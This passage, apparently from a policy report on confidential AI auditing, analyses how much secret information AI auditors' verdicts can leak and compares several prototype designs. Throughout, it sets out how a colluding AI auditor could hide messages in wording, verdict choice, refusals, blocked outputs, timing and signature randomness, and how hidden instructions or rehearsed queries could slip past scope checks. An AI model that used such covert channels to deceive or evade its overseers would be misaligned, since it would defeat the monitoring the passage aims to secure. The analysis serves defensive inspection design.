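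A reader can't tell from a report how much information it carries, because that depends on what else the auditor might have written. Suppose a report has 20 places where either of two words would do, such as "large" or "big". An auditor that secretly serves the verifier could use a prearranged code to hide 20 bits there, enough for both of the invented developer's smaller secrets and a ten-bit setting. If the report lists five findings, their order can carry almost 7 bits more, and a reviewer would see nothing wrong with the wording or the order.

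A reviewer can delete a sentence that plainly gives away a secret. The two sides could also have another model rewrite the report, to scramble any information hidden in the wording. But the choice of which findings to include could still leak information, and nobody could measure how much.

### Agentic Witnessing

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype that releases only answers from a fixed set. Each of the three parties has its own AI agent. The verifier's agent breaks a broad question, such as whether a program does what a published paper describes, into small ones. The developer's agent holds the files and supplies them on request. The auditor runs inside a *trusted execution environment*, a shielded part of a processor. It answers each small question with True, False, Unsure or Error and gives the verifier no explanation.

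An audit runs as follows:

1. The developer issues a signed ticket that limits how many questions the verifier may ask (40, for example) and how many requests for data the auditor may make per question (50, for example).
2. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of every file and signs the list. If it later supplies a file that doesn't match, the auditor stops the audit.
3. The verifier's agent sends a question, and the auditor lists, searches and reads files until it reaches an answer.
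4. The auditor and the developer each add every request and reply to a running hash and sign it, so that neither can later deny what passed between them.
5. The developer countersigns the answer, and the auditor sends the verifier a signed certificate. The verifier's agent then chooses its next question in the light of that answer.
6. At the end, the auditor writes a full report of its reasoning and encrypts it with the developer's key. The verifier gets a copy too, but only the developer can unlock it, for instance in court.

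Rowstron calculates that 40 answers of 2 bits each can leak at most 80 bits per session, too few to reconstruct a 256-bit key or a model's weights. But three sessions could leak 240 bits, enough to make the rest of the key easy to guess, so the developer has to limit sessions as well as questions. Even a single session could leak the invented developer's two smaller secrets and seven ten-bit settings.

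The 80 bits also cover only the answers, but the verifier receives the certificates and the encrypted report too. If the auditor is honest and the encryption is sound, these should reveal little beyond the length of the report. An auditor secretly working for the verifier could hide data in the random numbers that encryption uses. Cankaya is stricter and would not let confidential data leave the inspected site, even encrypted.

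Rowstron tested the prototype on 21 computer science papers whose code is public, treating the code as secret. The verifier's agent had to settle five questions about each project:

- Does the code implement the system in the paper?
- Did the paper's results come from this code?
- Is the code complete and tested?
- Is it of production or prototype quality?
- Is its cryptography correct?

The auditor used Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes, and the verifier's agent asked 38 small questions on average. Seven audits needed more than 40 questions, so the example budget would have cut them short if it had covered the whole audit.

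The prototype did well when asked whether the code and results matched the paper. It gave the expected "yes" in 37 of 42 answers, and Rowstron inspected the other five and judged that they seemed correct. For example, one project lacked the operating system changes that its paper described. When Rowstron gave the verifier's agent a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers were "no".

The questions about completeness, quality and cryptography don't depend on the paper, so swapping it should not have changed the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron thinks these were borderline cases. Rowstron also put the questions to Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the files, and its answers differed from 11 of the 63 original ones. The tool found that the source files were empty in one project that the prototype had judged complete and tested. This check was not independent, because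 the tool also had the prototype's answers to compare with its own.

These experiments measured accuracy and speed but not secrecy. Rowstron only emulated the shielded processor, and the auditor sent what it read to a model run by an outside company. An automated proof showed that the protocol itself never reveals the files to the verifier, but such a proof does not cover what the verifier could infer from the answers. Rowstron also had the prototype audit its own code and judge whether anyone had made a good attempt to extract information through the system. The verdict was that someone had made a low-quality attempt.

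The prototype did show that a verifier can obtain explanations without receiving any text from the auditor, because the verifier's agent turned the auditor's fixed answers into detailed written conclusions. For an early draft of Rowstron's own system, the agent correctly reported that the code lacked the query budget described in the paper. The agent wrote its conclusions from the paper, its own questions and the answers, so they can reveal no more about the files than the answers did, regardless of length. The answer to each further question reveals at most 2 bits.

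### What a bare verdict leaves out

A "flag" verdict may mean a forgotten form or a secret project, and follow-up questions help only if the verifier thinks to ask them. A fixed checklist can also miss serious problems. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) tested whether code written by Claude models met SOC 2, a security standard for companies that handle customers' data. Its first checklist gave a clean score despite three serious vulnerabilities. One allowed outsiders to run their own commands on the server, and another exposed every stored name and email address. An auditor free to write about anything it noticed might have reported them.

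The developer also needs an explanation so that it can find and fix the fault. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) proposes testing whether an inspector's findings are detailed enough by passing them to a reliable repair program and counting how often the repaired system complies. A one-word flag would presumably score badly on this test. The developer already knows its own secrets, so the auditor can give it a full report without revealing anything more to the verifier.

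If the developer disputes a flag, whoever hears the appeal also needs evidence. Rowstron's signed record helps by establishing which files the auditor read. If the developer hid instructions in those files to obtain a false "pass", the record preserves them, though the auditor may already have issued the pass. But only the developer can unlock the auditor's explanation, and a developer that has cheated has little reason to do so.

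However, an honest auditor can give away a secret when it explains its findings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments might enforce a ban on certain AI research. One of its 28 mechanisms is an AI that reviews a developer's code and outputs only findings relevant to compliance. Scher's example of a finding is "this code implements a novel training algorithm". Limiting the output this way is meant to keep proprietary details from human inspectors, but the finding still reveals that the developer has a new training algorithm, which may be what a rival wants to know. If the ban covered ten kinds of research, a plain "flag" would not reveal which kind the auditor had found.

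An auditor cannot reliably leave out everything sensitive, because it does not know what each reader already knows. War on the Rocks describes the same difficulty in AI arms control, where measures that add assurance may expose strategic information, and limiting that exposure leaves doubt.

### Reason codes, confidence and pointers

Several formats fall between a bare verdict and free text. With *reason codes*, the auditor picks its explanation from an agreed list, such as "notice missing" or "notice filed late". One choice from a list of eight codes can carry at most 3 bits. *VERDI* (2026), a method for AI models that judge other models' work, breaks a judgement into separate claims and gives each an outcome from a fixed set, such as verified, fabricated or not found. An inspection that released one of those three outcomes for each of ten claims could carry at most about 16 bits.

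A list of codes cannot anticipate every problem, but adding "other" at least lets the auditor signal that something unexpected needs attention. A code can also reveal a secret through its wording, as "new training method" would, so it is safer for codes to name the breach, such as "unreported run".

An auditor could also report how confident it is. *VERDI* derives one measure of confidence from the judge's recorded reasoning. It takes the steps that reach a conclusion and calculates the share that agree with the final verdict. With ten such steps, the share has 11 possible values, or 3.5 bits, and rounding it into three bands reduces this to 1.6 bits. Even an honest confidence level can be revealing, since a low-confidence "pass" suggests that the developer is close to the limit.

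*Pointers* identify the records that led to a flag. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could direct AI agents to search a company's data for possible violations that need further review. A list of three out of 10,000 records, in numerical order, can carry 37 bits. File names can leak more by revealing what a project is about, so the developer should give the records random numbers. A pointer is of little use to anyone who cannot open the record, so there is seldom a good reason to send one outside.

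Hausenloy and Li's inspector combines these forms by returning a verdict, a confidence level and the signals it cites as evidence. If the confidence had ten levels and the signals were three of 10,000 records, the output could carry about 42 bits, most of them in the citations.

### Limiting who reads the report

The two sides can restrict who reads the report instead of shortening it. If the developer reads it first, they can correct misunderstandings and remove secrets before the verifier sees the rest. But the developer can also remove anything embarrassing, and a dishonest developer will learn how the auditor looks for violations. The edited report is also still free text, so it can carry much more information than a fixed verdict.

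A better arrangement is to show the report only to a small panel that both sides have cleared. The panel reads it, opens the suspect records and sends the verifier its own fixed verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a "low-tech pathway" that could work here, in which auditors work inside the company under confidentiality obligations and use company devices and clean rooms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that some developers may be more willing to give deep access to on-site evaluators.

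Panel members will remember what they read, so how much they learn depends on how often they are called in. Scher recommends automated reviews that protect privacy by default and involve people only when necessary. A panel that meets only after a flag will see far less than one that reads a report every week.

The rule that triggers a review can still expose a developer's valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart discuss a system that monitors AI chip activity and lets inspectors read the code when the activity matches no approved pattern. Inspectors would generally need access to code whenever a new type of work with its own pattern appeared, so a developer's newest methods, which may be its most valuable, would be among the most likely to be reviewed. Scher and Thiergart offer a partial remedy for sensitive data. If a model produces similar chip activity whatever it is working on, inspectors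 can examine it while it handles harmless data, without seeing the sensitive data.

### Enforcing the format

Telling the auditor to answer only "pass" or "flag" is not enough, because the model may ignore the instruction and a verifier can hide a contrary one in its question. Rowstron therefore adds a fixed filter outside the model that lets through only the four permitted answers, always in lower case. If each letter could be upper or lower case, the four words could appear in 144 forms, and a 2-bit answer could carry 7.2 bits. Extra spaces and punctuation would add more.

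The safest filter compares the model's text with the agreed list and, if it finds a match, sends a stored message of fixed length, such as a single digit. For any other text, it sends the digit for "error". It never forwards the model's own text. Such a program is short enough for both sides to read every line and test every possible output. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already shown that organisations can inspect code together and then run it on one another's private data.

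Filters should be ordinary code because AI models can miss even simple, visible defects. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gave two AI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, 24 files of evidence about computer networks. Each file contained one of four kinds of planted defect, such as an outdated snapshot. Both models accepted all 24 files, while a program written to catch those defects rejected them all.

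The same experiment also shows the limits of a filter. The defective files passed the system's existing automatic checks because they were correctly formatted. In an inspection, a filter can confirm that "flag" is a permitted answer, but not that it is true or free of covert signals. It can check that a pointer is a whole number from 1 to 10,000 and sort several pointers numerically. It can limit a written report's length and vocabulary, but it cannot distinguish a harmless sentence from a damaging one.

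### A rule for choosing

The set of possible verdicts should be the smallest that lets the verifier decide what to do next, and any further explanation should go only to people already entitled to see the secrets. In the invented inspection, the verifier would ask for a review whether the auditor had found a violation or was unsure, so two verdicts are enough as long as the auditor flags doubtful cases as well as violations.

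Where a rule is exact, ordinary code can often produce the verdict as well as filter it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a check for model training. A program in a shielded processor loads the model's recorded state, repeats a few training steps and compares the results with the record. It returns "fail" if a hash does not match or a number differs by more than an agreed tolerance, and "pass" otherwise.

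Checking rules about what code means still requires an AI model's judgement. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?*, results from a scorer that searched for fixed patterns differed from an assessment of the code's meaning on 27 of 216 items. In 21 of those, the scorer rated well-written code too low.

| Type of question | What the verifier receives | Who receives the explanation |
|---|---|---|
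| An exact rule that ordinary code can check, such as whether training steps match their record | "Pass" or "flag": 1 bit | The developer |
| A clear rule that needs judgement, such as whether any code rewards a model for its chain of thought | "Pass" or "flag": 1 bit. Add "unsure" only if the verifier would respond to it differently: 1.6 bits | The developer, and a cleared panel after a flag or "unsure" |
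| A rule whose breaches call for different responses | "Pass" or one code for each response: 3 bits for eight possible answers | The developer, and a cleared panel after a breach |
| Which records caused a flag | Nothing beyond the flag | A cleared panel, which receives the pointers and opens the records |
| An open question, such as whether the records show a danger that the rules overlook | A fixed verdict from the panel | A cleared panel, which reads the written report on the developer's premises |

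## Leaks through the choice, failure and timing of answers

Even if a filter lets only "pass" or "flag" leave the sealed environment, an auditor can use those words to send a secret to a reader who shares a code with it. In the cheat described earlier, an auditor that secretly works for the verifier raises a false alarm only if the developer uses a certain training method. If the invented developer has kept both rules, the verifier would learn from a "flag" that the developer uses the method, while other readers would take it to mean a suspected violation.

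The developer knows that the flag is false but can't tell why. If honest auditors are wrong 10% of the time, like the fallible auditor described earlier, they would also falsely flag an innocent developer one time in ten. A developer that saw a 1% chance of such a code before the flag should raise its estimate to about 9%, which is too low to justify accusing a rival state of spying.

The auditor can leak a secret without lying. If a doubtful record could justify either "unsure" or "flag", the auditor can pick whichever word carries the signal, and no appeal could show that it chose wrongly.

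### Simmons's subliminal channel

Cryptographers call this way of hiding a message a *subliminal channel*. The name comes from *The Prisoners’ Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984), which imagines two prisoners planning an escape through messages that a warden reads. In an AI inspection, the auditor and the verifier are the prisoners and the developer is the warden.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains a one-bit version. The warden holds a key that decrypts every message, so he can check that each contains only the agreed text. But the sender secretly has two encryption keys, which turn the same text into two different ciphertexts, and the warden's key decrypts both correctly. The receiver learns one extra bit from which ciphertext arrived.

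The extra bit makes the messages easier to forge. In Simmons's example, every genuine message ends in 16 zeros, so a forger who sends a random ciphertext has one chance in 65,536 of passing. Giving each message two valid ciphertexts doubles that chance. The warden is unlikely to notice the channel, because detecting it can be as hard as breaking the encryption.

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, can hide much more. Many signature schemes need a fresh random number for each signature, and the sender can replace that number with a secret message. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, estimated that the most popular schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits per signature. A signed "pass" could therefore leak most of the invented developer's 256-bit key, although the word "pass" carries only one bit. The two sides can prevent this by choosing a scheme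 that allows only one valid signature per message, or by leaving out the signature and both watching the verdict arrive.

Simmons traced his discovery to an arms-control scheme that the United States was considering in 1978. It would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells the story in more detail. Trucks would move 100 missiles and many dummies between the silos, and a sealed unit in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile" with a checksum from a Soviet-built module. Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that the module could hide the silo's location in the checksum. Identifying one silo in 1,000 takes 10 bits. The first subliminal channels carried only a couple of bits, but two bits would narrow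 the search to about 250 silos. The United States never used the scheme, which Simmons attributed to its cost.

Simmons may well have misremembered which missile was involved in this story, but there is little reason to doubt that the idea for the channel came from treaty verification. He had already written in 1985 that he first thought of it as a way to cheat in treaty verification, although the treaty he mentioned was a ban on nuclear tests. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, also describe sensors that were meant to report the number of missiles but not their location, and say the prisoners were a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was still classified. But they cite Simmons's own papers, so their account isn't fully independent. A ScienceBlogs reader objected that the SALT II treaty did not require cuts in Minuteman missiles, and the article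 suggests that Simmons may have confused them with the MX. Science for the People's *Launch On Warning* does describe a plan to shuttle MX missiles between shelters as a shell game.

*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed a warden who mixes his own random numbers into each message he reads, which destroys the hidden content but still lets the receiver check who sent it. A filter that replaces the auditor's text with a stored digit similarly removes content hidden in wording and spacing. Neither the warden nor the filter can scramble the verdict itself, because the receiver needs it intact. To find out whether a "flag" is a covert signal, someone has to check whether it is correct.

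### When a refusal is an answer

An auditor who refuses any question whose answer would reveal a secret still leaks it if the decision to refuse depends on the secret. For example, if the auditor answers "no" when the invented developer doesn't use the training method and refuses to answer when it does, a refusal means "yes".

*Simulatable Auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) describes a case of the same problem that is harder to spot. A database refuses a question only when a true answer would expose somebody's secret number. Someone asks for the total of three people's numbers and learns that it is 15, then asks for the largest of the three, and the database refuses. The largest number can't be below 5, because the total would then be too small. If it were above 5, several combinations would fit, so the database would answer. The refusal therefore shows that the largest number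 is exactly 5, so all three are 5.

A limit on how closely a verifier may locate the invented developer's largest run could fail in the same way. Suppose the auditor must refuse any question whose true answer would leave fewer than four possible bands. The verifier already knows that the run is in bands 9 to 16, and asks whether it is above band 14. A "no" would leave six bands, so the auditor would answer. A "yes" would leave two, so the auditor would refuse, and the verifier could infer from the refusal that the run is in band 15 or 16.

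The solution is to base the decision to refuse only on what the asker already knows: the earlier questions and answers, and the new question. Kenthapadi and colleagues call such a decision *simulatable*, because the asker could have worked it out alone and so learns nothing from it. In the example, the auditor would check both possible answers, find that one leaves too few bands, and refuse regardless of which was true. It would also always have to refuse the question about the largest of the three numbers. The asker therefore loses some harmless answers, such as the largest number when the three are 3, 4 and 8.

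AI models also refuse for reasons nobody planned. A model trained to avoid dangerous biology may stop reading when it finds some in the developer's files, which reveals to the verifier what the files contain. Nobody can predict such a refusal without seeing the files, so it isn't simulatable. The filter should turn refusals into "flag", the verdict that the invented inspection already uses for doubtful cases. This leaves two outputs instead of three, though a refusal can still cause a false alarm.

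A developer's objections can leak secrets in the same way. If a developer objects to a question about a training method only when it uses that method, then whether it objects reveals whether it uses the method.

### When no answer arrives

Failures can leak information even when a system withholds every wrong result. *Checking Before Output May Not Be Enough Against Fault-Based Cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) showed this for devices that hold a secret key, such as smart cards. An attacker disturbs a step of the calculation that affects the result only if a certain bit of the key is 1. The bit is 0 if the card still gives an answer, and 1 if the card detects an error and returns nothing.

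Cankaya applies this to inspections in which several computers must agree before a verdict is released. The verifier's own computer could deliberately produce a wrong result, making the comparison fail and blocking the verdict. Each such failure can reveal one bit. Desmedt had noticed that a sender could also signal by making a protocol stop, but he didn't count this as subliminal because the warden sees it happen. It is hard to prove that a failure was deliberate, because a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory and cause the same mismatch.

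Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate before becoming suspicious. An accomplice could still leak information by staying within that limit. In the invented inspection, if honest faults block 1% of the 104 yearly verdicts, an honest system has four or more faults in about one year in 50, so four might seem a reasonable threshold for investigating. An accomplice could then cause three faults a year without triggering an investigation. Because it can choose which verdicts to block, there are 187,565 possible patterns of up to three faults, enough to carry 17.5 bits, which would cover both of the developer's smaller secrets and a ten-bit setting.

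Automatic reruns would allow a much lower tolerance. If a failed comparison runs again on the same question and random faults are independent, two failures in a row would happen by accident only once in 10,000 verdicts, or about once a century. The two sides could then investigate every missing verdict. An accomplice could still leak 6.7 bits by choosing which of the 104 verdicts to block, but it would have to expect an investigation. Reruns help only if the verifier can't see them, so the time at which a verdict is released must not depend on whether a rerun took place.

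An investigation also has to decide whether a fault was due to error or malice. Cankaya relies on the idea of a *covert adversary*, a cheat that will attack only if it is likely to go unnoticed. Such a cheat is harder to deter if it can blame a malfunction. One commenter on the draft argued that cheats could stay within the normal rate of false alarms until everyone learned to ignore the alarms. Cankaya calls for tests to identify common faults and for a procedure that ends by attributing each fault to error or malice, but leaves the procedure to later work.

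### When the answer arrives

If a verdict can arrive in any of 60 distinguishable minutes, its timing can add log2(60), or about 5.9 bits, to the one bit in the verdict itself. At 6.9 bits per verdict, the invented inspection could leak up to 718 bits a year instead of 104.

Timing can leak information without an accomplice, for example when an honest auditor stops as soon as it finds a violation. Rowstron's audits took between 20 and 85 minutes, so a verifier timing one to the nearest minute could distinguish 66 durations, a capacity of about 6 bits.

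Researchers have measured such leaks in commercial language models. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, studied methods that speed up a model when its next words are easy to predict. By timing encrypted traffic from open-source systems, they could tell whether a conversation was about medical advice or coding with more than 90% precision. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, used the sizes of encrypted packets as well as their timing. They tested 28 models and could often pick out conversations on a chosen topic almost perfectly. Padding the packets at random, sending words in groups and adding dummy packets each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely.

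Both attacks need a stream of text. If a sealed environment sends only one message of fixed length, an eavesdropper learns only when it arrives. But the auditor in Rowstron's prototype sent what it read to a model run by an outside company, and that traffic could expose much more.

The simplest defence is a fixed release time. The invented inspection could release each week's two verdicts at noon on Friday, even if the auditor finished early. Timing would then reveal nothing unless the auditor missed the deadline, so the deadline should leave plenty of time for reruns.

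*Batching* means holding several verdicts and releasing them together. If each batch is released as soon as its last verdict is ready, the timing can still leak information, but less often. If each release can fall in any of 60 distinguishable minutes, the timing of 104 separate verdicts can carry 614 bits a year, while the timing of 12 monthly batches can carry 71. Releasing batches at fixed times prevents this leak, although the verifier may have to wait weeks to learn of a violation.

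Random delay is weaker because it hides less as verdicts accumulate. Suppose an audit takes ten minutes longer if the developer uses the training method, and the sealed environment adds a random delay of up to an hour. If the verifier knows how long the audit takes in each case, each weekly verdict has a one-in-six chance of arriving at a time that is possible in only one case. The chance of this happening at least once in 12 weeks is 89%. The auditor must not choose the delays itself, or an accomplice could use them to spell out a message, just as Simmons's sender could use the random numbers in signatures.

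For weekly verdicts, fixed release times are the best choice, since nobody needs the answer within the hour.

### Cankaya's auditing environment

Cankaya has designed a sealed environment for rival states that tries to block most of these leaks without asking either side to trust the other's computers. It sits inside the developer's data centre and could be as small as three server racks. An inspection would run as follows:

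1. The verifier sends its question through a one-way optical line. The sending end has no receiver and the receiving end has no laser. The developer watches the line for any signal travelling backwards.
2. The developer supplies the records. Optical splitters copy the question and the records to at least three small groups of computers. The developer trusts one group, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each group has its own hardware, software and suppliers.
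3. Each group checks the records against fingerprints that the verifier received earlier, repeats the recorded computation to confirm that it is genuine, and looks for violations.
4. The groups compare their outputs. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.
5. A device under the developer's control converts the agreed output from light to an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. It sends the new signal in a batch or after a random delay.
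6. Splitters show the same output to both sides. They also return a copy to the verifier's computers, which check that the developer's device hasn't changed the answer.

The design avoids relying on a single computer that both sides trust, because Cankaya thinks building one is almost impossible. Researchers have hidden malicious changes in chips that are barely detectable even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An optical splitter is much easier to check, since in its simplest form it is two glass fibres fused together. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope, or replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

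| Part of the design | Leak it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One-way line for questions | Data flowing back to the verifier | Instructions hidden in the question |
| Comparison of outputs | A coded or false verdict from one group | A signal sent by blocking the verdict, and any false verdict that all groups share |
| Re-sent signal | Messages hidden in the light or in the exact time of sending | Whatever the verdict says, and some timing information if the delay is random |
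| Same output shown to both sides | Extra data sent to the verifier unnoticed | A code that only the verifier understands |
| Physical isolation, guards and sensors | Radio, sound and power-line signals | Signals too weak for the sensors, and corrupt guards |

The paper is a working draft, and some of its gaps affect secrecy. Some device has to send in each question before the splitters can copy it, and Cankaya has not settled who should control that device. The draft also leaves open how to supply electricity safely and how much leakage to accept from failures and retries. Every additional environment is another place that could leak, but sharing one between several data centres would mean moving secret records out of the buildings that hold them.

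### If the auditors share a flaw

Comparing outputs works only if the groups don't all go wrong in the same way. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a failure of this kind. If one person misses an error one time in ten, five independent checks should all miss it only once in 100,000. But in 2007, every check failed, and the US Air Force mistakenly flew six live nuclear weapons from North Dakota to Louisiana. Some crew members had skipped their inspections, and one had looked only at the wing without live weapons. Anderson explains that people slack off when they can rely on others.

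AI auditors with a common origin may share a flaw. The earlier suggestion was to use five auditors from five countries and let the majority decide. If each auditor has an independent 10% chance of secretly serving the verifier, the chance that at least three do is 0.9%. If all five are copies of one model that has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance of a compromised majority is 10%.

Cankaya's environment can still have the same weakness. If all three groups run the same auditor model in exactly the same way, they should reach the same verdict. Their agreement shows that no computer tampered with the model, but a hidden behaviour trained into it would produce the same false flag in all three runs.

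Using three different models solves that problem, but honest models sometimes disagree. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three agree on only 73% of verdicts. Requiring full agreement would block about 28 of the invented inspection's 104 verdicts a year, and nobody would notice a few deliberate failures among them. Reruns wouldn't help if the models kept disagreeing about the same doubtful records. A majority vote would always give a verdict and would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

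But a majority vote can still leak the secret if one auditor is an accomplice. Suppose one of the three auditors votes "flag" if the invented developer uses the training method and "pass" if it doesn't. Whenever the two honest auditors disagree, the accomplice decides the verdict. If the developer has kept both rules, the majority will flag it 19% of the time if it uses the method and 1% of the time if it doesn't. A developer that uses the method would eventually notice, because it would get about 20 false alarms a year instead of the three or so expected from three honest auditors. But the first flag would probably arrive within three weeks, before the developer noticed the pattern, and would make the verifier 95% sure that the developer uses the method.

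The developer can close this route by having the cleared panel review every flag before the verifier sees it. A false alarm would then reach the verifier as a "pass". The review must finish before the fixed release time, or the delay would reveal that the auditors had raised a flag. The panel members would see more of the developer's secrets, and the verifier would have to trust them not to hide a real violation.

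## Agreeing the questions in advance

A limit of one bit per answer cannot protect a one-bit secret, such as whether the invented developer uses a certain training method, because one truthful answer can reveal it. The developer can protect such a secret only by controlling which questions the auditor will answer.

Neither rule in the invented inspection mentions the method, so no developer would approve a direct question about it. The dangerous questions are those that appear to test a rule.

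### Three faulty questions

Suppose the invented developer's secret method reads a model's chain of thought to choose the model's next practice problem. The method never computes a reward from the chain of thought, so it breaks neither rule.

The verifier first proposes, "Does any training code read a model's chain of thought?" This question is broader than the rule, which covers only rewards. If nothing else in the developer's training reads the chain of thought, the answer reveals whether the developer uses the method. The verifier may have an honest reason for the broad wording, because finding code that reads something is easier than judging what the code does with it. The solution is to ask only about what the rule forbids: "Does any training code compute a reward from a model's chain of thought?"

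A question can also join a rule to an unrelated fact, as in "Has the developer left any large run unreported, or used an unpublished training method?" Suppose the secret method is the only unpublished one the developer might be using, and the verifier puts the chance of an unreported run at 1%. A "pass" proves that the developer doesn't use the method, and a "flag" makes the verifier 99% sure that it does. Because the flag is true, the developer couldn't overturn it on appeal, whereas it could overturn a false flag from a dishonest auditor. Deleting everything after "unreported" fixes the question.

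Two questions can each be harmless and still reveal a secret together. Suppose the verifier asks the repaired question about rewards. The auditor flags doubtful cases, and it can't tell whether choosing practice problems counts as a reward, so it answers "flag". A month later, the verifier asks the same question but adds that code may use the chain of thought to choose practice problems, and the auditor answers "pass". Many kinds of doubtful code could have caused the flag, and any developer that keeps the rule should get the pass. But if the records haven't changed, the two answers together show that the doubtful code was choosing practice problems, which is the secret. To prevent this, the two sides should agree before the first inspection whether the rule allows such code, and the verifier should then ask only one version of the question.

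### The auditor-in-a-box

Roy Rinberg, Ben Penchas and a colleague have built a prototype, described in *Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg, 2026), that restricts an auditor to answering questions within an agreed scope. The prototype runs an open-source language model inside a shielded processor like the one in Rowstron's design. The processor measures the program when it starts and signs the result, so both sides can check which program is running.

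In the system's main application, an AI company does the checking and its customer is the inspected party. Some customers insist that the AI company keep none of their conversations. The company can then examine only one message at a time, and may miss misuse that someone has spread across several. Penchas, Rinberg and a colleague (2026), in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, propose a compromise in which the company stores the conversations in encrypted form and only the box can decrypt them. It works as follows:

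1. The company and the customer write and sign a *plan*. This lists every step the box will take, each of which is either a piece of ordinary code or a prompt for a named model, and the outputs it may release. Any change to the scope needs new signatures from both sides.
2. The company submits a query, such as a description of the conversations it wants to find. A model in the box compares the query with the agreed monitoring policy. If the query is out of scope, it never runs.
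3. The box decrypts the conversations and runs the query.
4. Ordinary code searches the result for personal details and enforces a minimum group size. A further check compares the result with the policy before the company sees it. The plan can also limit the result to a single bit.

A rejection at the second step reveals nothing about the conversations, because the check uses only the query and the policy. But the check evaluates each query separately, so it could approve two queries whose answers together reveal a secret.

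The minimum group size has the same weakness. In Rinberg's worked example, a user uploads her chats, and a fictional AI company may ask only how many concern work and how many are personal, with a minimum group size of three. Suppose the company learns that there are 40 work chats and 60 personal ones, then asks again after she adds one more chat. If the answer is now 41 and 60, the company knows the new chat was about work, even though both groups were far above the minimum.

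Rinberg also proposes using the box to inspect AI companies. An outside evaluator would first work inside the company, look at its data and part of its code, and decide which questions were worth asking. One of Rinberg's examples is whether the company trains on its model's chain of thought. The evaluator would then turn each question into a plan that releases perhaps one bit a week, and would return periodically to look for new questions and check that each plan was still connected to the company's working systems. These visits matter because the box can report only on records that reach it, and a company could break the rule somewhere else.

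### Appeals and the public ledger

In Rinberg's system, a party that receives a flag has a fixed time to prove it wrong. It can show that the flag disappears after a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error. Or it can propose a second query that explains the flag, for instance by showing that what looked like a public figure's name is the name of an internal product. Both kinds of evidence stay inside the box, where the model examines them under prompts that both sides have signed. Rinberg argues that a party will have such evidence exactly when the flag is false. The process should therefore resolve "basically any dispute", and designers can set the auditor to flag more readily so that it misses fewer violations.

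This seems too optimistic when the evidence is secret. To clear its flag, the hypothetical developer would have to show that the doubtful code only chooses practice problems, which would reveal the method. It might prefer to let the false flag stand, and it would face that choice more often with a more sensitive auditor. Other disputes are about what a rule means, which no record can settle. The cleared panel could hear these appeals when it reviews flags, before the verifier sees any verdict.

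An appeals process also lets a dishonest party test the auditor by submitting slightly different versions of a record until one passes. To deter this, Rinberg proposes a public ledger that the box can add to but nobody can delete from. It records each time a query is rejected or an appeal succeeds or fails, but not the contents of the queries or the data. A long series of failures would suggest that someone is searching for a weakness, since an honest party would leave only an occasional successful correction.

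However, the ledger can't record practice that happens elsewhere. The model is open, so either side can run an identical copy on its own computers and experiment until it finds a trick that works. Shumailov and colleagues warn of the same problem with open models. For example, a verifier could rehearse questions to find one that gets past the scope check. Rinberg suggests that the box choose at random among several models, so that a trick would have to work on all of them. Each side could also add its own detector for hidden instructions, which the other side couldn't inspect or practise against.

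The ledger can leak information too. After a successful appeal, the model adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Anyone can read this summary, and five tokens of free text can carry up to 78 bits, so a reason code would be safer.

The prototype runs example plans from start to finish on real shielded hardware, and outsiders can check the running program against the published code. But it is only a demonstration, in which anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data, and a restart may erase the plans. Rinberg acknowledges that nobody motivated to break its guarantees has tested it.

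### How chemical weapons inspectors limit their questions

Inspectors already work with agreed questions under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects commercial chemical plants, which have trade secrets to protect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for American companies, explains that inspectors take samples only to check whether the plant has any undeclared chemicals on the treaty's lists. American officials hosting an inspection also negotiate which listed chemicals the inspectors will test for, and how, before they allow any sampling.

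The inspectors' equipment enforces this limit. It separates a sample into its components and measures a characteristic pattern for each. Software then compares these patterns with a library of relevant chemicals and treats a match above 80% as an identification. The final result shows only the chemical the inspectors were looking for. McGuire and Martin (1997), in *A Data Analysis Routine to Protect Confidential Information During GC-MS Analysis*, quote the requirement behind this design, that instruments should record relevant chemicals and suppress everything else. The inspectors' portable instrument also shows only whether a chemical is present, not how much. But the software works from a file of the full measurements, so the plant still has to control what happens to that file.

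The Bureau generally proposes that a plant test a sample from the same point before the inspectors do, so that the plant can prepare for any problem. The invented developer could likewise run the agreed auditor on its own records first. A dishonest developer might use this trial run to find and remove evidence, so the developer should have to commit to its records beforehand.

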